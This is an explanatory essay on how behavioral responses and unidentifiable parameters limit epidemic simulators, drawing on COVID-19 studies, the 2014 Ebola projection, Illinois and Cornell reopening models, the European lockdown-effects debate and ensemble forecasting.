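In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson estimated how much of the change in the United States was voluntary. They used phone location data on visits to more than two million businesses in the spring of 2020, and compared businesses in the same commuting area but on opposite sides of a state or county line, where the rules differed. Customer visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those 60 percentage points. Most of the rest came from people's own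 choices. Visits began falling before the orders, and fell further in counties that reported more deaths.

This share applies to shopping trips, not to infections. A stay-at-home order in one county may also have alarmed people in the next, and if so, comparing the two counties understates the order's effect. American orders were also loosely enforced, so the estimate is little guide to the effect of stricter lockdowns elsewhere. Even so, a simulator that attributed the whole fall in visits to the orders would have overstated their effect by a factor of about eight.

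### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

Economists faced this problem decades earlier. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy is a poor guide to the effects of another, because people take the policy into account in their decisions. For example, governments had seen inflation and unemployment move in opposite directions, and hoped to lower unemployment by allowing higher inflation. Once workers and firms expected the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the old relationship no longer held.

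The plateau of 71 deaths a day shows how this happens in an epidemic. Suppose a new treatment halves the fatality rate. A health ministry's simulator keeps β at the value estimated from the past month, when infections were steady, so it predicts that deaths will fall to about 35 a day. But people were staying home because of the deaths. When deaths fall, they go out more, and infections climb until deaths are back at 71 a day, with twice as many people catching the disease. The treatment still saves lives over the whole epidemic, because immunity builds up twice as fast and the plateau ends sooner. But the ministry's prediction for next month's hospitals is wrong, even though its simulator matched the previous month perfectly.

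Lucas wanted economists to model the decisions behind such relationships. For an epidemic, this would mean estimating c and k and deriving β from them. This approach helps only if c and k are stable, and the movement data from the 17 states suggest that they aren't. As the public gets used to deaths, c in effect rises.

A prediction can have a similar effect even when no policy changes. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. If θ is a predictive model and D(θ) is the data that results once people act on the model's predictions, then the model is "performatively stable" when it is the best fit to D(θ), the data it helped to create.

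For example, suppose 1,000 people will die next month if nobody hears a forecast, and every 100 deaths in a published forecast prompt enough caution to prevent 60. Then

deaths = 1,000 − 0.6 × forecast

Suppose 1,000 people would die in a month without a published forecast, and each forecast death prevents 0.6 real deaths. If an agency forecasts 1,000 deaths, 400 people die. If it then forecasts 400 for the next month, under the same conditions, 760 die. If it keeps using each month's deaths as the next forecast, its forecasts swing above and below 625 by smaller and smaller amounts, approaching the only forecast that comes true when published. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges in this way as long as the data respond weakly enough to the model. In this example, the swings would grow if each forecast death prevented more than one real death.

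An exaggerated forecast can save more lives than an accurate one. If the agency publishes a forecast of 625 deaths, 625 people die, but if it publishes 1,000, only 400 do. An agency might be tempted to exaggerate, but people who notice will stop reacting, and the 0.6 will shrink. Weather forecasters don't face this dilemma because, as Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021) points out, a decision to evacuate doesn't change where the hurricane goes.

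### The 2014 Ebola projection

In September 2014, Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They projected that if current trends continued, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. By that date the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases, or fewer than 50,000 after the same correction, which multiplies reported cases by 2.5. Quanta Magazine reports a final death toll in West Africa of less than 12,000.

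The modelers defend the figure as a projection for an unchecked epidemic. When they published it, they said it assumed no additional interventions and no change in community behavior, such as burials that exposed mourners to the virus. The same paper also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by the same January date if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that limited transmission, with safe burials.

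The figure is so large mostly because the model holds behavior fixed while infections grow exponentially. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. At that rate, cases double six to eight times in four months, which multiplies them by 64 to 256. Few communities would keep burying their dead in the same way after that many deaths.

So the defense is correct, but it also implies that the headline scenario was never likely. Supporters add that the figure frightened governments into sending help. Some of that help arrived too late to explain the decline in cases. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that 11 treatment units built by the US military in Liberia had treated only 28 Ebola patients. Most of the decline there must have come from other outside help, such as burial teams, and from changes Liberians made themselves. A projection that left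 out such changes could show why action was urgent, but it was a poor guide to how many beds to build.

### Illinois

Universities faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale in 2020, and two published enough about their simulators to compare the simulators' assumptions with what students did. *Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022) describes an unusually detailed agent-based simulator that researchers built at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Its 46,850 simulated people followed individual schedules based on real timetables. They included 7,000 students who went to bars or parties on Thursdays and weekends, and there were parties in the dormitories every night. The simulator also tracked virus in the air, with an infected person giving off 4 units an hour in a quiet class and 150 in a loud bar.

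The plan depended on testing. If an infected person isolates immediately after a positive result, testing prevents any later transmission. The researchers calculated that testing everyone once a week would leave 71% of transmission, and testing twice a week would leave 45%. In the simulator, with an R0 close to 3, masks and distancing alone could not bring the reproduction number below 1. Adding twice-weekly tests lowered it to 0.35, and adding contact tracing and an exposure-notification app lowered it further to 0.19.

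These results assumed that everyone complied with testing, isolation and quarantine. KFF Health News' *Students’ Mass Migration Back to College Gets a Failing Grade* reported that the model had projected fewer than 500 cases for the whole semester, though The Daily Illini's *Professors highlight issues with University’s COVID-19 predictions* (2020) put the projection at 700. The university found more than 1,900 cases between 16 August and 14 September.

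Some students had gone to or hosted parties after testing positive. Ahmed Elbanna, who led the modeling with Nigel Goldenfeld, told The Daily Illini that the baseline scenario had assumed people who knew they were infected would isolate. He also blamed slow test results, though he thought they mattered less. Brent Roberts, a social scientist at the university, had warned on 16 August that more students would ignore the rules than planners wanted to admit.

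Rebecca Lee Smith, an epidemiologist on the team, explained that nobody had data on how students would socialize and that the modelers didn't like to make up numbers. Their reluctance is understandable, but leaving people who break isolation out of the model meant assuming there would be none, which was the least plausible assumption.

If a fraction q of infected students isolate when told to, testing twice a week leaves about 1 − 0.55q of transmission in place. If 60% isolate, about 67% of transmission remains, which is hardly better than testing once a week with perfect isolation.

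But average compliance can't be the whole explanation. Ranoa and colleagues report that with 60% compliance the full program would still have held the simulated reproduction number at 0.5, low enough for an outbreak to die out quickly, and they later estimated that real compliance was mostly between 50% and 70%. The surge probably happened because the people who ignored their test results were also the ones who went to parties. Goldenfeld described "willful noncompliance by a small group of people," according to Deccan Herald. In a simulator that spreads noncompliance evenly, most people who break isolation go to class or the library, where they infect few others.

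On 2 September, the university told undergraduates to limit themselves to essential activities for two weeks. It tested students three times a week in buildings with many cases, cut testing for staff and graduate students to once a week, and used text messages to get infected undergraduates into isolation faster. The share of people testing positive each day fell from a peak of 2.86% on 30 August to 0.25% on 12 September. The peak came three days before the order, so some students may already have become more careful, and Ranoa and colleagues say they cannot determine the effect of these measures. By 12 October the university had counted 2,645 cases since mid-August, only about 700 of them in the four weeks after 14 September.

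The 2022 *Nature Communications* paper presents the autumn as a success. It reports more than a million tests, no COVID-19 hospitalizations or deaths in the campus community, and no evidence of transmission in classrooms. In its comparison with other US counties that have large universities, the surrounding county had about a third fewer cases than expected and less than a quarter of the expected deaths, after allowing for age, social vulnerability and state.

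Those outcomes are good, and the university achieved them while holding classes in person. How much the testing program contributed is less certain, because masks, distancing and testing all began together and there was no control group. The county comparison may also reflect differences that the statistical adjustment missed. Goldenfeld defended the simulator in more modest terms, telling Quanta Magazine that its purpose was to see whether a set of measures could work, not to predict the number of cases on a given day. The simulator did help with one important choice, by showing that the university's original plan to test once a week was too slow. Testing more often is better at almost any level of compliance. But whether the campus could open without further limits on social life depended on the behavior the baseline left out.

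### Cornell

Cornell University's modelers used a simpler compartmental simulator but paid more attention to what students would do under each policy. Frazier, Cashore and colleagues (2022) explain in *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* that many students had already signed leases in Ithaca, Cornell's home town, and many said in a survey that they would return even if all teaching moved online. Closing the campus would therefore still leave many students in town, and Cornell would find it harder to require tests or enforce rules on gatherings.

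The modelers built this into the online option. It included students living off campus who could take two tests a week but often didn't. Lower population density reduced transmission among these students, but weaker compliance with masks and distancing increased it. The comparison needed four extra parameters that nobody had measured, so the team drew 200 combinations of plausible values for all the uncertain parameters and simulated both options with each. The in-person semester led to fewer infections in almost every case, and where it led to more, the difference was small.

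When Cornell announced in June 2020 that it would reopen, Associated Press (2020) reported the university's finding that an online semester could infect two to ten times more people than an in-person one. A naive simulator would have reached the opposite conclusion because it would have assumed that online teaching reduced contacts and that students stayed at their parents' homes.

Cornell also planned for the possibility that it was wrong. It tested undergraduates twice a week and chose a swab from the front of the nose over a more sensitive but less comfortable one, because discomfort might make students skip tests. The team also simulated a rule for shutting the campus if confirmed cases passed a threshold, and found that the rule limited the damage under the most pessimistic assumptions.

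The campus had fewer than 250 infections that autumn, close to the middle scenario. Frazier and colleagues say the match was accidental, because plausible changes in a single parameter could move the projection by more than 500 infections. They put more weight on the result falling within their range. They too had missed something about student life: members of fraternities, sororities and varsity teams spread the virus much more than other students did. Testing those groups more often would have made better use of the same tests, and Cornell began doing so in the spring.

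The outcome supports the projection for the in-person semester, but it doesn't test the comparison that decided the policy, because the online semester never took place. When the team reran the simulator with parameters fitted to the real autumn, it found that an online semester would have done as well only if more than 80% of returning students had kept taking optional tests. That finding still relies on the simulator's assumptions about unsupervised students. Cornell's better result also doesn't show that its modelers were better than those at Illinois, which had nearly three times as many undergraduates. But Cornell's modelers did ask how people would respond to the option they were rejecting. Accounting for that response can change which policy ranks higher, unlike adding more detail about airborne droplets.

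### Whether modeling behavior improves forecasts

For a long time, researchers who put behavior into epidemic models had little data to test those models. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compares three models on the first wave of COVID-19 in Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago de Chile and the South African province of Gauteng. All three share an SEIR core with ten age groups and differ only in how people's contacts change.

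The mobility model uses Google's movement data to measure the change in behavior. If visits fall by 40%, it multiplies transmission by 0.6², or 0.36, on the assumption that a contact needs two people to be out. The compartment model adds a group of cautious susceptible people, who have a lower risk of infection. People join the group as reported deaths rise and leave it faster when much of the population is healthy and unworried. The third model reduces transmission directly, using a formula based on recent and total reported deaths, much like the rule for β above.

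Gozzi and colleagues fitted each model to weekly deaths up to a given week, forecast the next four weeks, then moved forward a week and repeated the process. They scored the forecasts with a measure that penalizes misses and overly wide intervals, and divided that score by the score of a naive forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level. A ratio below 1 means the model beat the naive forecast.

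| Model | Median ratio | Forecasts better than the naive one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious compartment | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| Mobility data | 0.67 | 60% |
| Death-driven formula | 0.83 | 58% |

So modeling caution explicitly did about as well as measuring people's movements, and slightly better over all the forecasts combined. But the mobility model had the best median score in six of the nine places, and the compartment model in the other three. Some models did worse than the naive forecast in particular places, as the mobility model did in Bogotá. People there had begun staying home early in 2020, before the virus was widespread, and the model wrongly estimated the reproduction number to be below 1 while cases and deaths went on to rise.

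These scores do not show how much behavior adds to a forecast, because the main comparison does not include the same SEIR model with fixed behavior. All three models beat two simpler methods that fit growth curves to deaths, but those methods also lack the rest of the epidemic model. Pant and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which behavioral models predicted unseen data better than models without behavior. Those studies and their own fits make an improvement likely, at least for a first wave in which people reacted strongly. Gozzi and colleagues also used final, corrected death counts, which forecasters in 2020 didn't have.

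The gain requires extra assumptions. The compartment model needs four extra parameters, for how fast people become cautious, how strongly deaths affect them, how much caution protects them and how quickly they relax. The death-driven formula needs two. The mobility model fits no extra parameters, but it depends on the squaring rule and, for forecasts, on the assumption that people will keep moving around exactly as much as they did last week. The compartment model fitted the data more closely in seven places, but when Gozzi and colleagues penalized the models for their fitted parameters, it was the most probable in four and the mobility model in five. In a model with flexible caution, the effects of something else, such as a more transmissible variant or a breakdown in the reporting of deaths, can also look like a change in behavior.

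None of the three models separates voluntary caution from obedience to orders, which is the larger limitation when choosing a policy. Each can forecast deaths while government measures and the public's mood change together, as they did in 2020, but can't show what would happen if the government lifted an order and the public stayed afraid.

The models also differ in their estimates of how contagious the virus itself is. In Santiago de Chile, R0 was 4.2 in the mobility model and 1.9 in the compartment model, although both fit the city's deaths about equally well. Without immunity or voluntary caution, stopping the spread would require blocking about 76% of transmission if the mobility model is right, and about 47% if the compartment model is.

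## Parameters that the data cannot pin down

The two estimates of R0 for Santiago de Chile come from models with different equations, but a single model can also fit the same case counts with different values of R0. Suppose almost everyone is susceptible at the start of an outbreak and cases grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, doubling each week. In the SIR model, the early growth rate is the transmission rate β minus the recovery rate γ, so early case counts determine the difference between the two rates but not the rates themselves. If people stay infectious for 5 days on average, γ is 0.2, β has to be 0.3, and R0 is 1.5. If they stay infectious for 14 days, γ is about 0.07, β is about 0.17, and R0 is 2.4.

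Suppose a government is choosing between cutting everybody's contacts by 40% and isolating every infected person five days after they become infectious. In this model, isolation prevents 37% of transmission if the average infectious period is 5 days and 70% if it is 14 days.

| | 5-day infectious period | 14-day infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Re with 40% fewer contacts | 0.90 | 1.44 |
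| Re with isolation on day five | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Cutting contacts ends the epidemic in the first case but not in the second, where infections keep growing by 3% a day, doubling about every three weeks.

A program that searched a simulator with the 5-day setting would choose the contact cut, because 0.90 is lower than 0.95. With the 14-day setting, it would choose isolation by a wide margin. The case data constrain only the difference β − γ, so they do not determine the infectious period. The winning policy's whole advantage can therefore come from the value the modeler happened to enter for that period, and the modeler could not tell this from the score.

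A free parameter does no harm if the policy's effect doesn't depend on it. The transmission rate β is the number of contacts per day times the chance that a contact passes on the infection. Case counts cannot distinguish ten contacts with a 3% chance from five contacts with a 6% chance. But a 40% cut in contacts reduces β by 40% either way, so a government choosing that policy doesn't need to know which is true.

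### Perfect data and real data

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine its value, assuming that the model's equations are right. The contact rate and the chance of infection per contact can't be identified separately, because only their product affects the number of infections. Practical identifiability depends on the available data, which are noisy and stop at today's date. *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024) cites a definition under which a parameter is practically identifiable if its confidence interval is finite, and notes that a best-fitting value may exist even when the interval is infinite. Fitting software can therefore return a precise-looking number for a parameter that the data barely constrain.

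The infectious period in the example is structurally identifiable if the data cover the whole epidemic. The 5-day disease would peak with 6% of the population infectious, and the 14-day disease with 22%. But if one person in ten thousand is infectious at the start, it takes nearly seven weeks for the infectious share to reach 1%, and even then the two curves differ by only about 6%. Ordinary irregularities in reporting could hide a gap of that size. The government has to choose a policy before the curves separate clearly.

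This problem is common in practice. *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) cites an analysis of the Wuhan outbreak which found that non-identifiable parameters were the main reason predictions varied so widely.

### Infections that nobody counted

Policies often depend on something the data don't include, such as the number of infectious people without symptoms. Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, worked out how far an error in the measured quantities can spread to the hidden ones. They consider every small change to the unknown parameters and calculate

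μ = the largest possible value of (change in the hidden curves) / (change in the measured curves)

A high μ means that some change in the parameters barely alters the measured curves but greatly alters the hidden ones. In four versions of a simple model with symptomatic and asymptomatic cases, μ ranged from about 5 to 34.

They then fitted a nine-compartment model to Italy's first wave. Italy published daily figures for four of the compartments: people isolating at home, people in hospital, detected recoveries and deaths. By allowing different parameter ranges, they found two settings that matched all four series equally well. In one, 12% of new infections began without symptoms, and there were practically no undetected asymptomatic people at any time. In the other, about 45% began without symptoms, and the number of undetected asymptomatic people peaked at 25,343.

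Testing people who feel well would look almost useless under the first setting but could look valuable under the second. Gallo and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty makes the model questionable for choosing policies, though they still value such models for exploring scenarios. The two settings show that the ambiguity exists, but not how wide the full range is.

*Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern with a different simulator. Several scenarios gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but very different numbers of infected and immune people. The researchers varied only four uncertain assumptions, so they call the resulting variation a lower bound.

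### Why nobody could date the peak

In late March 2020, Spain's cases were still rising, but more slowly each day. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares et al., 2020) explains why forecasters could not predict the date of the peak by extending that curve.

Their model adds a compartment to the SIR model for susceptible people in confinement. People enter it at rate q and leave it at rate p, for instance to do essential jobs or because they ignore the rules. In the long run, a fraction p/(q + p) of susceptible people remain exposed, so infections eventually shrink only if

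R0 × p/(q + p) < 1

Growth slows in the first weeks whether or not the measures meet this condition, because people are still moving into confinement. The slowdown alone can't show whether a peak is coming.

Suppose confinement begins when cases are growing by 30% a day. In one version of the epidemic, the growth rate falls toward −2% a day, closing 7% of the remaining gap each day. In the other, it closes 9% of the gap each day but falls only toward +2%. Over the first 18 days, the two case counts never differ by more than about 7%. The first epidemic peaks on day 40, but in the second, confinement never brings a peak. By day 90, the second has more than eight times as many active cases.

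Spain closed its schools on 11 March, and Castro and colleagues first fitted their model to data ending 18 days later, on 29 March. The model matched the past well and gave a 26% chance that confinement would stop the epidemic's growth. Cases peaked around 18 April. That peak is compatible with the forecast, because outcomes with a 26% chance are common and because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the fit ended. The researchers think the uncertain outlook justified that closure.

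Even after the peak, when the model was refitted with data up to 9 May, the predicted date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 still ranged over about three months.

They also tested the method on complete, noiseless data generated from their own model, using parameters under which confinement fails. When they fitted only the growth phase, the forecasts still spread further apart over time, with a 3% chance that confinement would succeed. In principle, exact data and the right equations would determine all of this model's parameters. But any realistic fitting method has to allow for some noise, and exponential growth then turns small differences between parameter values into large differences between forecasts.

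Changes in behavior make the date of the peak still harder to predict. *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) uses a different model, in which transmission responds to the epidemic. A fairly small response could delay the peak by up to 50%.

Castro and colleagues conclude that no one can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it is still spreading. They recommend publishing probabilities instead. A government can act sensibly on a 26% chance of success, probably by tightening its measures. It would be worse off with only the best-fitting curve.

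### CovidSim's 940 inputs

Castro and colleagues' model has four main parameters. CovidSim, the simulator behind Report 9, has 940 inputs, though many, such as vaccination settings, had no role in its COVID-19 runs. In a later sensitivity study, researchers narrowed the list to 19 influential inputs with help from the Imperial team. They gave each a plausible range, based on data or expert judgment, and ran the code 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios combined case isolation and household quarantine with social distancing and closures that switched on and off according to the number of new intensive-care patients.

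Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The average across the 3,000 runs was nearly twice as high, and a few settings gave totals five or six times the original figure. The standard deviation averaged about 20% of the mean for the inputs and was 61% of the mean for deaths, so the code amplified the uncertainty roughly threefold, compared with twofold in the looser scenario. Three inputs accounted for between half and two thirds of the variation in deaths: the time between infection and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and how much distancing reduces contacts.

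This is a test of sensitivity, which is related to identifiability but distinct from it. The researchers kept settings that failed to match recorded deaths, and discarding them would have narrowed the range. But two of the three most important inputs describe how people carry out measures that Britain had not yet tried when the Imperial team wrote Report 9, so British data could not have determined their values at the time.

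Even the wide range did not cover Britain's actual deaths very well. They rose earlier than in most of the runs, probably because the epidemic began sooner than Report 9 assumed. Varying 19 inputs does not correct an error in the starting conditions or the equations. The study also examined the number of deaths under each scenario, but not whether the uncertainty would change which policy came out best.

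### How much lockdowns did in Europe

The best-known argument about identifiability during the pandemic concerned a study by another Imperial team. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, used deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 to estimate the effects of five measures: advice on social distancing, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdowns. In their model,

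Re = R0 × exp(−the sum of the effects of all measures in force)

so Re changes only on days when a measure begins. Averaged over the countries, it fell from 3.8 to 0.66, a drop of about 82%. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdown cut transmission by 81%, and said that the measures came too close together to identify the other effects separately. They calculated that all the measures together had prevented 3.1 million deaths, compared with a simulation in which Re stayed at its starting value. They acknowledged that people would have changed their behavior anyway, which makes that comparison too favorable to the measures.

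The formula shows how hard it is to separate the effects of different measures. An 82% drop in Re requires the effects to add up to about 1.7. If a country bans events and locks down on the same day, the lockdown could account for all of the 1.7, or each measure could account for half by cutting transmission by about 58%. Re follows exactly the same path in both cases.

*Identifiability issues in estimating the impact of interventions on Covid-19 spread* (Gustafsson, Jaldén and colleagues, 2020) quantifies how well the data can separate the effects of the five measures. Governments in the 11 countries introduced all the measures within 22 days, and most of them within a single week. Using a simplified version of the model, the paper calculates the best precision that any unbiased method could achieve. The combination of effects that the data determine best is close to a simple sum of all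 five, and its variance is about 200 times smaller than that of the worst-determined combination. The data from spring 2020 are therefore fairly good evidence of the measures' combined effect but poor evidence of their individual effects.

When the data are weak, a model's estimates are determined by its assumptions. Flaxman and colleagues used Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value is before seeing the data. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that the prior for the measures' effects favors one dominant measure. By their figures, its density is about 28,000 times higher when a single measure accounts for almost all of the total effect than when all measures contribute equally. Comparing only two points exaggerates how strongly the prior favors a dominant measure, but the direction is clear.

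Some of the same researchers also published a critique in *Nature*. *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2020) focuses on Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues' model includes an extra, country-specific effect for the last measure each country introduced. In Sweden this was the ban on public events, which the model estimated cut transmission by 71%. In the other ten countries, the same kind of ban had an estimated effect of less than 2%.

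In the model's estimates, event bans worked only in Sweden, the one country that had no lockdown, which would be a strange coincidence. Soltesz and colleagues suspected that the model attributed most of the effect to whichever measure came last, and they tested this by changing some debatable definitions. Sweden limited gatherings to 500 people on 12 March and to 50 people on 29 March, and either date could count as its ban on public events. It moved high schools and universities online but kept schools for younger children open, which may or may not count as closing schools. Depending on these choices, the last measure was the event ban, the school closure or the advice on distancing, and each time the model attributed most of the effect to it. Soltesz and colleagues accept that the measures reduced the spread of the virus, but argue that the data cannot show how much each one contributed,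 including lockdown.

In a reply that *Nature* printed with the critique, the Imperial team concedes that the original paper could have been clearer about the large special effect needed for Sweden, and agrees that data from a single country cannot separate the measures. In Britain, for example, lockdown and the ban on events began on the same day. But the team wanted to know what worked in most countries, and argues that data from all the countries together can answer this because the timing of their measures differed. The probability that lockdown was the most effective measure was 76% in the version of the model that Soltesz and colleagues preferred, and 96% to 100% in the alternatives.

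The team also simulated epidemics in the 11 countries with the real dates of the measures. One measure had a large effect, averaging 59%, and the others had effects of about 5%. The simulations also included an extra change in transmission at a random time, which the fitted model did not account for. The model still identified the measure with the large effect, whether it was lockdown, school closure or self-isolation.

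This is decent evidence that the result isn't just an artifact of the dates. But the extra change came at a random time, and people probably didn't become cautious at random. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) shows that in most of these countries people began to move around less before the lockdown. The model may therefore attribute the effect of voluntary caution to official measures.

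Chin and colleagues compared this model with another from Imperial, in which transmission follows Google's movement data. By eye, the two fit daily deaths about equally well, but the movement model did better on standard statistical criteria. For Britain, the first model estimated that Re fell from 3.4 to 0.7 when lockdown began, while the movement model estimated that most of the fall had already happened by then, leaving Re at 1.1. In four of the ten countries with lockdowns, the movement model put Re below 1 before the lockdown could have had any effect.

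Chin and colleagues conclude from this that the claimed benefits of lockdown are "grossly exaggerated", but their evidence doesn't support so firm a conclusion. The movement model is no more stable than its rival, since its estimate of Re at the start of Belgium's lockdown fell from 4.8 to 1.4 when they added data up to July. A low Re on the first day of a lockdown also doesn't show what would have happened without one, because people might have become less cautious. A third model combined movement with official measures. The effect of lockdown in that model was not statistically significant with data up to May, but the interval ran from a slight increase in transmission to an almost complete stop, so it ruled out very little. The effect became significant with data up to July.

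A study quoted in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) compared eight countries that had mandatory stay-at-home orders and business closures with Sweden and South Korea, which had no strict orders. In nine of the ten countries, case growth fell significantly after the government acted, but the study found no clear additional benefit from the mandatory measures.

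The evidence that transmission fell a great deal is much stronger than the evidence for how much each measure contributed. A government that planned to repeat everything it had done in March would not need to know each measure's contribution, but one that wanted to ban events and keep everything else open would. If lockdown caused nearly all of the reduction, a ban on events alone would leave Re at about 3.7. If the two measures contributed equally, the ban would leave Re at about 1.6, and milder additional measures might be enough to bring it below 1. An optimizer that assigns a penalty to each measure would drop the ban on events in the first case and might keep it in the second.

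### Getting more out of the data

The most direct remedy is to measure the free parameter some other way. If clinical studies show how long patients remain infectious, the choice in the opening example is easy. Gallo and colleagues prove that fixing one parameter at a known value, or measuring one more variable, never makes the remaining unknown parameters harder to identify.

This guarantee covers precision, not accuracy. If officials enter 5 days when the true value is 14, the model fits the early cases just as well, but the policy it recommends is wrong and appears more certain. Flaxman and colleagues report a related effect, in which assuming a shorter time between one infection and the next lowers the estimate of R0.

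Antibody surveys reveal infections that testing missed. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that 5.5% of Spain's population had caught the virus by early May 2020, very close to the result of a large national survey. The match supports the fatality rate they had assumed. Such a survey would also help to choose between Koenen and colleagues' scenarios, which differ in how many people are immune. Surveys are much less useful for settling the argument about lockdowns. If two ways of dividing the credit between lockdowns and other causes give the same path for Re, they also give the same number of infections, so a survey can't distinguish them.

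A government can separate the effects of two measures only by using them separately. If half the districts in a country ban events first and lock down two weeks later, while the other half do the reverse, the two effects no longer coincide. Chin and colleagues argue that randomized trials of such measures are feasible. But districts infect each other, and a government facing a fast epidemic has good reason to introduce everything at once, even though it learns least that way. Soltesz and colleagues hoped that lifting and reimposing measures would eventually provide the missing variation, and it does help, but the public may respond differently the second time.

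When new data won't arrive in time, modelers can still report what each policy does under every parameter setting that fits the existing data. In the opening example, they would tell the government that isolation works for both infectious periods, while the contact cut works for only one. The government could then choose isolation without knowing the infectious period. If no policy worked under both settings, the comparison would at least show which number was most worth measuring.

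Frazier and colleagues did something similar at Cornell before it reopened. They simulated the in-person semester with 2,000 combinations of plausible parameter values, spread evenly across the ranges, and fitted a simple formula to see which parameters affected infections most. This is practical for a fast model with a modest number of uncertain inputs. CovidSim has 940 inputs, too many to cover this way, so modelers have to choose which to vary and may leave out one that matters.

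### What a good fit can hide

A close fit shows that at least one setting of the parameters reproduces the data. A model with a missing mechanism can often fit closely too, because its other parameters can take values that reproduce the missing mechanism's effects. Castro and colleagues' model matched Spain's cases well, but its typical fitted values, β = 0.425 and a removal rate of 0.021 a day, imply an R0 of about 20, compared with Flaxman and colleagues' European average of 3.8. The removal rate is so low because diagnosed patients stayed on the official list of active cases for an average of 48 days, far longer than the 14 days of infectiousness that rival models suggest. Castro and colleagues accept that such values are "effective" parameters, which need not match anything a doctor could measure.

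They also cite a study in which an SIR model reproduced Wuhan's case data better than an SEIR model, although COVID-19 does have an exposed stage. Someone who chose between the models by fit would leave that stage out. The model would then be useless for judging a plan to trace people and quarantine them before they become infectious, because nobody in the simulator is ever infected but not yet infectious.

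Checking every parameter setting that fits the data does not solve this problem, because all the settings share the same equations. Both columns of the opening table assume a constant recovery rate. If everybody stays infectious for exactly five days, the same early growth of 0.1 a day implies an R0 of about 1.27. Cutting contacts by 40% then lowers Re to 0.76 and ends the epidemic. Isolating people on day five achieves nothing, because they have just stopped being infectious. A government that compared both columns would have chosen isolation as the safe option, even though its simulator fitted the early case counts perfectly.

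## What combining several models can and cannot fix

To guard against wrong equations, a modeler needs other models, preferably ones that other people built. Researchers call a group of models used together an ensemble. They can average the models' predictions, or test each policy in every model and keep the results separate.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose N models predict next month's hospital admissions. Each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors is then Nσ² for the individual models plus N(N − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the error variance of the average:

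σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Only the second term shrinks as more models join. With σ = 1, the average has the following error, as a standard deviation:

| Models | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.71 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of models does no better than averaging two with independent errors. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the models share. If every model predicts 1,000 too few admissions on average, the average of 20 or 2,000 models will too.

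Disagreement between the models also understates their error, because errors they share don't make their predictions differ. The variance of their predictions around each other is only σ²(1 − ρ). With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, that gives a spread of 0.71σ. A modeler who assumed the errors were independent would divide this by √20 and expect the average to be off by about 0.16σ, but the true figure is 0.72σ.

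Averaging several models reduces the optimizer's curse. In the health ministry's example, a ministry that relies on a single simulator overrates the top scorer of 100 equally good policies by about 2.5 points. Averaging 20 models with independent errors cuts this to about 0.6. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ministry still overrates its choice by 1.8 points, and adding more models barely reduces the error.

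The most damaging errors are the same in every model but differ from policy to policy. Averaging the models does not remove them, and a search over policies can still find them.

### Forecast hubs

During the pandemic, hubs collected forecasts from many teams in a standard format and combined them every week into an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, including the hub's ensemble, on their forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts covered 79 weeks from April 2020. As in Gozzi and colleagues' comparison, a score below 1 means a model did better than a naive forecast that deaths will stay at their latest level.

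The ensemble had the best overall score, 0.61. The two best single models were close behind at 0.63 and 0.64, but nine of the other 26 models did no better than the naive forecast. Only the ensemble beat the naive forecast in every state and territory, yet it made the best forecast less often than any other model. With so many models, one of them is usually more accurate than the average, but it is rarely the same one.

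Combining models also reduced overconfidence. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the IHME's model.

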